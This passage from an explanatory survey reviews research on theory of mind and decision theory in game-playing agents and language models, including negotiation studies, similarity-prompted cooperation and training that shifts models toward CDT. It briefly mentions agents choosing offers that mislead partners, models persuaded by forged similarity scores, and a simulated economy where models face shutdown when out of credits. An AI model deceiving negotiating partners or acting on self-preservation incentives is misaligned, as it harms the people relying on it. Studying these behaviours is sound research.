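The pattern also appears in an earlier study, *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij), where agents chose each move with probability proportional to its chance of winning, rather than always picking the best one. Order-1 agents averaged at most about 0.9 against order-0 agents, while order-3 agents never reached 0.3 against order-2 agents.

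Predictability matters more than the number of moves. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each of the five moves loses to two others, so knowing which move an opponent wants to beat doesn't reveal which of the two it will choose. In the earlier study, the order-1 agents' best average fell from 0.9 to 0.3. In the 2013 version of this game, slow-learning order-2 agents lost to order-1 agents.

In further tests, de Weerd and colleagues found that remembering more of the opponent's past behavior seemed to help agents more than theory of mind did in simple games like rock-paper-scissors. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not provide.

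### Negotiating without knowing the other's goal

Deeper reasoning in a competitive game can only move payoff from one player to the other. To test whether it can also raise the players' combined payoff, the same team used Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade colored chips. Each player starts in the middle of a five-by-five board of colored tiles and must hand in a chip of the matching color to enter a tile. A player earns 100 points for each step toward its goal, 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. The players may need different chips, so a trade can help both, but they still compete over how to divide them.

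*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) describes a version of the game in which two players take turns making offers until one accepts or walks away. Neither knows the other's goal, and both lose 1 point for each round of offers. The agents played 200 practice games and then 1,000 scored ones, each on a new board.

An order-0 agent learns which trades its partner tends to accept. If the partner has accepted 220 of 250 offers of two chips for one, the agent estimates an 88 percent chance that it will accept the next one. An order-1 agent also infers the partner's goal from its offers, since nobody would ask for a trade that left them worse off. An order-2 agent knows that its own offers reveal its goal, so it can choose offers that communicate that goal or mislead its partner.

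Two order-0 agents negotiated well when both had learning speeds of about 0.2, gaining more than 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. But an order-0 agent earned more by learning more slowly, because it kept repeating its demands until its partner gave way. If neither agent learned at all, negotiations failed and both lost points for the wasted rounds. This situation is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, to which De Weerd and colleagues compare it, because an agent whose partner never gives way does better by giving way itself.

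An order-1 agent prevented the breakdown, but its order-0 partner benefited more. The order-0 agent did best with a learning speed of 0, when it conceded nothing and left its partner only a small gain. The order-1 agent accepted this because it was still better than no deal. It resembles the agents in a commitment race that give in because they correctly predict what a stubborn opponent will do.

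Order-1 agents could also misjudge their partners, because they assumed that others learned at the same speed as they did. When an order-1 agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less had to make the first offer to an order-0 agent, it expected its partner to be stubborn and walked away without offering anything. Two order-1 agents created the most value when both learned quickly, but each had an incentive to lower its speed to about 0.2, which left less to share.

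Against an order-0 partner, an order-2 agent did no better than an order-1 agent. Against an order-1 partner, the order-2 agent usually got the larger share, whichever player moved first and however quickly either learned. Two order-2 agents divided the gains fairly evenly, and the learning speed that was best for each of them was also best for the pair, so neither had an incentive to become more stubborn at the pair's expense. However, their highest joint gain was lower than that of two order-0 agents, partly because order-2 agents spent extra rounds on offers they expected their partners to reject.

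The team also had 27 students each play eight games against agents of orders 0, 1 and 2, without telling them that the agents differed. The students earned 60 points more than the order-0 agents and 50 points less than the order-1 agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the order-2 agents. The students' offers looked more like second-order reasoning when their partner also used it. They did better against order-0 agents than the simulated order-1 agents had, but the students' games differed from the simulated ones in that each allowed at most six offers, had no cost per round, and used a board that the researchers had selected to distinguish the orders.

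### Negotiating against a rival

Adding a third player changes who benefits. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two proposers each make one offer to a responder, who accepts the better one or neither. Everyone can see all the goals and chips. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, on a smaller scoring scale than before. The researchers tested theory of mind of orders 0 to 4 in three environments. They ran each pairing 5,000 times, with 1,000 practice games before the one that counted.

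In the most predictable environment, where the board, chips and goals never changed, a proposer facing an order-0 rival gained about 15 points at order 0 and 16.8 at order 1, and higher orders added nothing. When the rival used theory of mind, the proposer did better at order 2 than at order 1 and better still at order 3, but order 4 brought no further gain.

The responder gained most from the proposers' deeper reasoning:

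| Order of both proposers | Gain for each proposer | Gain for the responder | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 28.1 | 56.9 |

An order-2 proposer raised its offer only when it expected a generous offer from its rival. The competition left each proposer with slightly less than if both had stayed at order 0. Much as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player could gain by reasoning further than its rival, but neither gained when both did. Unlike in that game, the deeper reasoning helped a third party and raised the total value.

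When proposers reasoned at order 3 instead of order 2, their own payoff rose but the responder's did not, and the total gain did not increase significantly.

Theory of mind helped much more when the environment was less predictable. When the goals changed every game, order-0 proposers gained only a little. When the board and chips changed too, order-0 proposers gained nothing, while an order-1 proposer facing an order-0 rival gained 22.0.

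Part of this large difference comes from the design of the order-0 agents. In the 2022 study, these agents learned separately about every combination of board, chips and goal. Since there are 5²⁵ possible boards, they almost never saw the same situation twice, and they kept asking for all the responder's chips. The order-0 agents in the two-player study also faced a new board every game, but they learned from how many chips each side gave up and often reached good deals. A similar rule would probably have reduced the advantage of order 1 in the 2022 study.

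### Which orders survive in a population

An order of theory of mind that earns more in a single match may still die out. De Weerd and colleagues describe *Theory of mind: Did evolution fool us?* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), an evolutionary study of similar learning agents in which types that earned more became more common. In hide-and-seek, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only agents with the highest order survived.

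Devaine and colleagues treat the battle of the sexes as a cooperative game, although the players' interests partly conflict. Both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The population settled at two thirds order-2 agents and one third order-1 agents. For such a mix to be stable, both types must earn the same on average, so an order-1 agent would gain nothing by switching to another order.

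Franke and Galeazzi (2014) studied randomly generated games that players encounter only once. De Weerd and colleagues report that, in these games, each level of reasoning had an advantage over the level below but not necessarily over every simpler type, since level-0 players could sometimes invade a population of only deep reasoners.

These models measure what an agent earns per game, but not how long it takes to earn it. Time also matters in *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population* (Berends, 2024), a master's thesis supervised by de Weerd and Verbrugge. Agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 had to trade for the resources they needed. Any agent that failed to collect enough died, and a copy of a randomly chosen agent replaced it, occasionally with a mutation that could change its order.

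Agents with theory of mind did better in individual negotiations, but the order-0 agents outlasted them. The agents with theory of mind took significantly longer to reach agreement, so they more often failed to collect enough resources and eventually went extinct. Berends got the same result in a second experiment, in which agents remembered individual partners and could refuse to negotiate with incompatible ones.

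Both findings can be true. For example, if deeper reasoning makes each trade worth 20 percent more but take 50 percent longer, the agent earns only 80 percent as much per hour (1.2/1.5). In the 2015 negotiations, each extra round reduced the score by only 1 point, while gains could run into the hundreds, so slow bargaining had little effect. Whether an extra order of theory of mind is worth having depends on how much the agent could otherwise earn in the extra time it takes.

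### Language models that must choose differently

Deeper reasoning can hurt performance even when two players always receive the same payoff, so that neither can gain at the other's expense. Earlier experiments with language models sometimes found this effect, and researchers attributed it to the models' limited ability or to overthinking. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose another possible cause, a mismatch between the two agents' orders of theory of mind.

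The agents used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from late 2024. An order-0 agent chose its move from the current situation. An order-1 agent first predicted the move of an order-0 partner and then chose the move that best fit that prediction. An order-2 agent did the same with an order-1 partner. Unlike de Weerd and colleagues' agents, these kept the same order throughout.

In the simplest task, two agents each chose A or B for 15 rounds. Each earned 5 points if their choices differed and nothing if they matched, for a maximum of 75 points each. Each agent saw only its partner's last move, and they started from a round in which their choices had matched. In two other tasks, agents crossed a small grid without blocking each other. In the fourth, based on the video game *Overcooked*, they had to cook and deliver a soup. The table gives average results over 30 runs, with a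 range where they depended on which agent had which role. The last three columns show the number of steps, where fewer is better and a failed run counts as the maximum number.

| Orders of the two agents | A or B (points, maximum 75) | First grid (steps, maximum 30) | Second grid (steps, maximum 30) | Cooking (steps, maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
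| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

Pairs succeeded when their orders differed by exactly one. Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents that both switch, or both stay, keep matching forever. In this task an agent's behavior depends only on whether its order is odd or even, so a pair of order-2 agents does no better than a pair of order-0 agents.

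Copies are at a disadvantage here because the players have to make different moves. A correlated reasoner that knew its partner was a copy could still do well by looking for the best policy for both to follow, such as choosing at random until their moves differ and then each repeating its last move. Random moves match half the time, so the pair would lose about one round on average and earn about 70 points each. Neither agent would need to estimate the other's order.

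Mu and colleagues instead designed an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2, tracks how often each simulation predicts wrongly, and responds to the prediction from one of them. They tried two rules for selecting the order. The first always picks the order with the fewest errors, while the second picks at random, giving more weight to orders with fewer errors. Both rules worked well with fixed-order partners, earning between 70 and 75 points in the A-or-B task.

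Under the first rule, two copies of the adaptive agent scored 0 in that task because both made the same errors, revised their estimates in the same way, and kept choosing the same move. Under the second rule, a pair averaged 68 points, close to what the random policy would earn. Randomness let the two copies settle into different roles, which more accurate predictions alone could not do.

A good fit between the agents' orders of theory of mind matters less when several moves can succeed. Mu and colleagues gave the agents a third option and made the model's choices more random. Badly matched pairs then earned between 40.5 and 66 points, while pairs one order apart earned between 46.5 and 74. The researchers made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

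### Why the type of game matters

De Weerd and colleagues suggest that theory of mind is most useful when agents without it find others hard to predict. Players in competitive games have a reason to be unpredictable, which hurts opponents that rely on past behavior. When a game is cooperative, players want to be predictable, so a simple learner can often coordinate without modeling anyone's beliefs. Higher-order reasoning still helped partners agree sooner in an earlier communication game.

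The A-or-B task shows that this can fail even when both players want to coordinate. If two agents adapt in the same way at the same time, each makes the other's prediction wrong. They would coordinate if one of them kept its behavior steady. The language-model agents couldn't learn this because their orders were fixed. The Groningen agents could have switched to a lower order, although two identical agents might have switched together.

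Mixed-motive games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, show the least regular pattern. In two-player negotiations, first-order theory of mind prevented breakdown but left the larger share to a stubborn order-0 partner. Agents reliably benefited only once they reached the second order. When there was a rival and only one offer each, the first order was already beneficial, and most of the additional value went to the responder. The benefit of theory of mind therefore depends as much on the bargaining rules as on its order.

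### Costs, design choices and correlation

Each additional order of theory of mind requires more computation, which the comparisons don't penalize apart from the small penalty for longer negotiations and the time that Berends's agents lost. To make one move, an order-2 language-model agent has to work out what it would do at order 0, how an order-1 partner would respond, and what to do in return. The adaptive agent has to simulate three possible partners as well as make its own choice.

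Researchers also wrote the rules that define each order. De Weerd and colleagues' agents assume that others learn at the same speed as they do, and the results in Colored Trails often depend on that speed as much as on the order. The language models make more flexible judgments at each step, but the surrounding program sets the number of steps. Neither approach shows which order an agent would adopt on its own, or whether it would reason accurately at that order.

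None of these agents treats its own choice as linked to its opponent's, which is the most important limit on comparing them with logical decision theory. A higher-order agent does predict others by running its own decision procedure from their position, but it always models them as lower-order than itself. An order-2 agent, for example, can only model opponents up to order 1. The agent also finishes predicting before it chooses, and holds the prediction fixed while comparing its options.

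If the Groningen agents played the prisoner's dilemma from our running example and treated each round as a separate game, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, they would all defect. An order-0 agent would defect because defection gives it a higher payoff whatever move it predicts. An order-1 agent would expect this and defect too, as would agents of every higher order. Two copies of an agent would therefore earn 1 each per round however deeply they reason, whereas two copies that took into account that their choices are correlated would cooperate and earn 2 each.

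If the agents could instead base their predictions on the previous round and plan ahead, even an order-0 agent, which has no theory of mind, could learn to cooperate with tit for tat until the last round.

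## Language models told that their opponent is similar

The Groningen agents finish predicting their opponent before they choose. A language model can also use its own choice as evidence about an opponent that reasons as it does. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models do this. They kept the game the same and changed only the score in the prompt for how similar the opponent's decision-making was to the model's own. Every game lasted a single round, so patience and reputation cannot explain the cooperation they found.

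### A score from 0 to 100 percent

The main game has the same payoffs as the running game. In the prompt, Kundu and colleagues tell the model to maximize its own points and give it a similarity score, for example that the other agent's decision-making is 70 percent similar to its own. They explain that the score describes how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. They add that each agent is independently pursuing its own points and that the other agent sees the same information. The model replies with a probability for each move. They collected ten replies from each of nine models at every score from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10.

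When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score. Its cooperation rate rose only slowly with the score.

Qwen 3.5 27B and five other models always defected when told that their opponent was 0 percent similar and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Of the other five, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, then fell back to zero.

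Each score is based on ten replies, so a figure like Haiku's 70 percent could easily be off by 15 percentage points. But the gap between models that always cooperate with a near-copy and models that never do is far too large to be sampling error.

### How the models use the number

In the replies that Kundu and colleagues examined by hand, many models treated the score as the probability that the opponent makes the same choice. They then had to decide what the opponent does otherwise. Most assumed that it defects, as an independent rational player would. A few assumed that it does the opposite of whatever they do. The two assumptions give different values for defecting:

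| Score | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting, if the opponent otherwise defects | Value of defecting, if the opponent otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the similarity score is the correlation b, cooperation has the higher expected payoff above 50 percent; if the score is the probability that the two players' choices match, the threshold is 75 percent. The prompt does not specify which of the two it is, so a model that reaches full cooperation at 60 percent and one that does so only at 80 percent may both be calculating correctly.

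GPT 5.4 mini and Haiku also accepted that a 100 percent similar opponent would make the same choice, but they used this fact only after concluding that defection is better whatever the opponent does. They then inferred that the opponent would reach the same conclusion. A correlated reasoner instead uses the similarity when comparing the two options. This explains how Haiku could defect against an exact match but cooperate at 80 percent similarity, where some of its replies calculated the expected values of 1.6 and 1.4.

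Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximizing one's own payoff was prominent for every model at every score, while appeals to the players' combined welfare were mostly absent. Appeals to "superrationality" became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the reasoning at high scores. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's name for the argument that players in symmetrical positions will reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind. These arguments look like EDT, since they compare what the opponent will probably do given each choice, but FDT would recommend the same moves in this game.

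### Changing the stakes, the effort and the wording

If a model is weighing a correlation, the score at which it starts to cooperate should depend on the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 should leave that score unchanged, and it did. Raising the benefit of cooperation to the other player from 2 to 5 or 10, while keeping the cost at 1, should lower the threshold from 50 percent to 20 or 10 percent. With these larger benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 percent, but GPT 5.4 mini still never cooperated. When Kundu and colleagues replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes, the models made up their own numbers, usually the standard payoffs, and used them to calculate.

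Only Gemini was tested at different levels of reasoning effort. There were four settings, and the lowest asked for a decision without any written reasoning. Gemini's behavior was broadly the same across them, but its switch from defection to cooperation was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, close to the ideal of defecting below 50 percent and cooperating above it. More reasoning did not bring back defection against similar opponents, as it might have if Gemini had spent it on the dominance argument.

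Kundu and colleagues also described the same relationship as a difference, so that "70 percent similar" became "30 percent different". This changed how some models played, although the wording should not matter. Gemini hardly changed and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Haiku defected throughout.

The models also departed from the theory in a three-player game, where each player can contribute 1 to a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. Each contribution therefore returns 0.5 to every player. If each of the other two players is linked to the contributor with probability b, contributing changes the contributor's payoff by b − 0.5 on average, so the threshold is still 50 percent. Only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60 percent upward. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Haiku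 stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity, both of the other players follow suit only a quarter of the time. That may explain the low contribution rates, but it isn't a good reason for them, because a contribution from just one other player is enough to cover the contributor's net cost of 0.5.

A score of 0 percent also caused confusion. In Chicken, most models usually swerved, and did so more often when given any score. At 0 percent, however, Gemma always drove straight and Gemini did so 30 percent of the time. Their reasoning was that a completely different opponent would do the opposite and swerve. But a correlation of b = 0 means only that the opponent's choice does not depend on one's own, so both players may still drive straight and crash.

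### Scores that measure nothing

A similarity score should matter only if it helps predict the opponent's choice, so Kundu and colleagues told the models where the score came from. Seven of the sources were existing sets of test questions, on subjects from moral dilemmas to career interests. An eighth was the similarity game itself, and the other two were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls. An outside process generated these random results and assigned them to each agent, regardless of the agent's own answers. The prompt asked the models to think hard about how much the source mattered.

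The stated source of the similarity score mattered very little. The models cooperated at about the same rates whether the score was said to come from decision-theory problems or from questions like how much they would enjoy driving a bus. Only Haiku's behavior changed much. When given any source, it cooperated more as the score rose and no longer dropped to zero at the top. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized scores from coin flips and die rolls as noise, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when those scores reached 100 percent. Gemini and Haiku responded to these scores as they did to the others. In another condition, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

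Kundu and colleagues conclude that a score may work as "a persuasive label". However, even in the coin and die conditions, the prompt went on to state that the other agent's decision-making *was* that percentage similar to the model's own. A model that believed this sentence and overlooked the useless source was trusting a false premise rather than responding to a bare label, and it might still have reasoned correctly from that premise. In either case, a user's agent could lose points to a stranger with a forged score.

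### Correlation, concern for similar agents, or a label

In these experiments, DeepSeek was the most convincing correlated reasoner. Its threshold moved with the payoffs, the wording had little effect on it, and it mostly dismissed the noise. Gemini calculated just as well but accepted its input uncritically. Gemma rejected most of the noise but stopped cooperating when the same fact was phrased as a difference rather than a similarity. Haiku's choices depended so much on phrasing that they give little evidence of a consistent approach to the correlation.

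Concern for the other player explains the choices equally well, because in the running game it has the same threshold as the correlation b. If an agent's concern for its opponent rises in step with their similarity score, it will switch at the same point as a correlated reasoner, and its threshold will fall in the same way when cooperation becomes more beneficial. The models' written reasoning rarely mentions anyone else's welfare, which is evidence against this explanation, but such reasoning is not always a reliable record of why a model did something.

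Because different motives can lead to the same behavior, Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose changing one condition at a time so that the motives predict different choices. For example, a model that cooperates with a copy because it cares about the group should continue when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that cooperates because the two share a goal should stop. An experimenter can test for hopes of future reciprocity by varying whether the other agent will ever learn of the decision. The experimenter could also tell the model that a very similar opponent has already defected by mistake. A model that cooperates because the two choices are correlated would then defect, but one that cared enough about the opponent would still cooperate.

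Perrault and Wilder tested their approach in a simulated economy in which model instances earn credits, pay for their own computation and shut down if their balance falls below zero. In one scenario, a model with 9 credits faces a charge of 10 and assigns tasks, each with its own pay, to itself and another model, which never sees the choice. They found that different frontier models had substantively different reasons for their behavior. They also warn that current models don't have very stable dispositions, and that changing the framing or suggested role can alter behavior dramatically.

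### A correlated stranger and a correlated self

Telling a model that it faces a copy of itself changes both who the opponent is and how likely the opponent is to make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026), a study of more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, separated the two in controlled experiments. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when they expected the opponent's choices to match their own. Their apparent loyalty to themselves therefore came from the expected correlation.

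Both EDT and LDT would recommend this, since neither gives weight to a shared name. The result also counts against the idea that models simply favor their own kind, but it doesn't show whether they reason their way to cooperation or have learned to treat "will reach the same conclusion" as a cue to cooperate. Cuhel and colleagues also found large differences between model families. The same instruction to be rational made some cooperate more and others less, possibly because some families understand rationality in the causal sense and others in the correlated sense.

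In repeated games, the seven models differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited their opponents. These traits determine whether cooperation survives an error and which player ends up with more, so two models that respond alike to a correlated opponent in one round may still get very different results over many rounds. Cuhel and colleagues used a model's behavior in 5 to 10 trial scenarios to predict its behavior in new ones. Their predictions accounted for about half of the variation on average, and 70 percent at best.

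In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica ran a public goods game over several rounds and told some of the models that they were playing against themselves. This raised contributions in some conditions and lowered them in others. The models seldom mentioned it in their reasoning, though a few remarked that both players were AIs with similar abilities. Expected correlation could explain both results, because a model that expects its copy to contribute has reason to contribute too, while one that expects its copy to hold back does not. Long and Teplica say they are uncertain about the cause.

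### Similar models that are told nothing

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports the opposite test, in which the partners' actual similarity varied but nobody told them about it. The test used 276 pairs drawn from 23 openly available models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model paired with itself. The similarity score compares the patterns of activity inside two models when they are given the same texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92.

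Four of the eight games involved cooperation. In one, a player gave a one-word hint for a secret word and the other player guessed the word. The other three each lasted five rounds, and the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round. The table shows how much the outcome would improve if similarity rose from 0 to 1, after allowing for how well each model does in general.

| Game | Outcome measured | Improvement |
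|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Correct guesses | 88.2% |
| Public goods | Each player's total money | 34.8% |
| Divide a dollar | Each player's total money | 29.9% |
| Guess two thirds of the average | Closeness to the target | 4.5% |

Only the public goods game resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The pot grew by 30 percent and the two players split it, so a player who contributed a dollar lost 35 cents and gave the other player 65. In a single round, a correlated reasoner would contribute if b were above 0.54. In the other games, the players mainly had to understand or anticipate each other. In divide-a-dollar, for instance, they got nothing if their demands added up to more than a dollar.

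The effect in the public goods game remained when the researchers controlled for the difference between the two players' contributions. Across the cooperative games, similarity also predicted success better than whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) or were close in size. Similarity mattered most in the early layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that shared understanding of words and meanings is a central factor. That would help two models communicate and predict each other, but it is very different from either one reasoning that its own choice is evidence about its partner's. The internal score is also not an estimate of b, which general similarity does not guarantee.

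### What cooperating models earn

Kundu and colleagues also had five models (Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma) play one another with similarity scores based on their real answers to four sets of questions. To get the scores, they either counted how often two models gave the same answer or had each model judge how similar the other was after seeing its answers, its explanations or both. The table gives the average payoff in the running game, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

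| Questions used | Agreement rate | Judged from answers and explanations | Judged from answers only | Judged from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

With the best agreement-based scores, the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain over mutual defection. In a rough comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, only enforceable contracts did better. But the models gained almost nothing when the score came from expert questions in mathematics, economics and computer science, because they gave different answers and treated this as a reason to defect. When the models judged similarity themselves, they tended to rate every opponent as similar, especially after reading each other's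 explanations. Their scores depended more on which model was judging than on which model was being judged.

The average payoff also doesn't show how payoffs are distributed among the models. Suppose that four of five models always cooperate, the fifth always defects, and each plays all five, including its own copy. The average payoff is 1.8, equal to the best result in the table, but the four cooperators earn 1.6 each and the defector earns 2.6. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score in the first experiment, so an opponent that cooperated because of a high similarity score would have earned 0 against it. The cooperators are in the same position as the LDT agents in Wei Dai's tournament, except that they are also given a score that wrongly indicates that their opponent is like them.

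### Which decision theory models favor

A model's moves in one game need not reflect a general view. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems that tests whether a model has such a view. Some questions measure capability, such as whether a model can work out what EDT or CDT recommends. Others measure attitude, and one of these is about what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy, which chooses second without seeing the first move.

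Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Oesterheld's team found the trend first. In a later analysis, the developers of the questions found a correlation between capability and attitude of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 overall. They don't know why. One hypothesis is that all models lean toward EDT and the more capable ones apply it more accurately. But general capability still predicted a model's attitude after the researchers controlled for how well it understood the particular scenario. Training data could also be the cause, since the internet contains a good deal of writing in favor of one-boxing.

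Kundu and colleagues chose several of their models partly to keep costs down, so if the trend carries over to behavior, their results may understate how readily the strongest models cooperate with similar opponents.

The name "EDT" may be misleading here. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, points out that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT, and suggests that the trend instead reflects FDT's pattern of decisions, which the test cannot capture. The developers agree that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost every question in the set. However, their breakdown of the answers gives the FDT interpretation little support. Of 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT, FDT agrees with EDT on 13, so the model was departing from both. Only two were cases where the theories differ because FDT would stick to a policy that was best before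 the agent learned its situation.

The answer is clearer when researchers ask models to name the correct theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. However, stating a preference is easy, and none of these questions affects the model's own payoff.

### Training can change the answer

The August 2026 reinforcement learning experiment with Kimi K2.6 shows how such a preference might erode. Kimi played against copies of itself in games where a player who cooperated gave up 1 point and the copy gained 2, as in the running game. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

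Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. With the running game's payoffs, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators among its 15 opponents and scores 0.93, while each defector meets 8 and scores 2.07. The average is 1.5, so training strengthens defection and weakens cooperation by equal amounts. A defector outscores a cooperator by 1.13 however many of the 16 cooperate. If all of them cooperate, each scores 2, but training reinforces none of them because none scores above average.

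The method therefore removes the advantage that correlated reasoners have, which is that they do well together. The same thing happened to the LDT agents in a population with random matching, but here it happens within a single model. One could fairly object that this is a different game from the one in the prompt. Rewards measured as differences from the group's average always add up to zero, so even an LDT agent that knew this would have no reason to prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

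The change spread to abstract questions. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Twenty-four attitude answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had favored only EDT. In 20 attempts before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational. Afterward, it agreed 18 times.

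The researchers think companies are very unlikely to train models on exactly this kind of game. Ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction more weakly, but there could be far more of it, and the researchers have no good estimate of the overall effect. Deliberate training toward some other view might also easily undo the effect. Kimi's new opinion was not firm. When the researchers asked whether the LessWrong forum, many of whose members favor cooperation, recommends irrational behavior in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the trained model answered no all 20 times, apparently reasoning its way to the view that cooperation was rational after all.

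## Language models that reason for longer

Training on the game itself shifted Kimi's preference. Developers more often change a model by making it think longer before it answers. Longer thinking could lead a model to the dominance argument for defecting, or to the long-run benefits of cooperating.

### What counts as more reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. If it behaves differently from an ordinary model, the cause may be this training, other differences between the two models, or both. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which compares the GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 generations in the prisoner's dilemma, acknowledges that the two generations also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning.

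Researchers can instead keep the same model and change its token budget, the amount of text it may write before answering. Many models have an effort setting for this, but it can have little effect. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost exactly the same amount on arithmetic problems at low and high effort. The setting seemed to act mainly as an upper limit.

A longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily contain more layers of belief about the other player. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), more reasoning effort did not significantly change scores on two tests of theory of mind. The Groningen researchers could set an agent's order of theory of mind directly, but none of the experiments below did so. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025), an early study of GPT-4, came closer by having the model predict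 the other player's move before choosing its own, which improved its coordination in one game. The study also found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once.

### Single rounds

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied the number of reasoning steps GPT-4o took in a single-round public goods game. Four players could each contribute to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly. With five or six reasoning steps, its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it was 33 percent. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

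They also compared pairs of models from four companies. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 | 96 |

The large drops in cooperation are between models with different training. Turning Claude's thinking feature on or off made little difference. DeepSeek V3 almost always defected, although Li and Shirado classify it as a non-reasoning model.

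These figures measure cooperation, not payoff. Switching to defection would have raised a model's payoff against an unrelated player but lowered it against a copy that also switched.

The contrast between the two kinds of model has since largely disappeared in single rounds. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, one of which has the same payoffs as the running game. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

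The instructions may also matter, since Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points and did not say how similar the other player was. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that defected here, cooperated at every level of reasoning effort in Kundu and colleagues' version of the same game when the prompt described the opponent as very similar.

### Groups that can reward and punish

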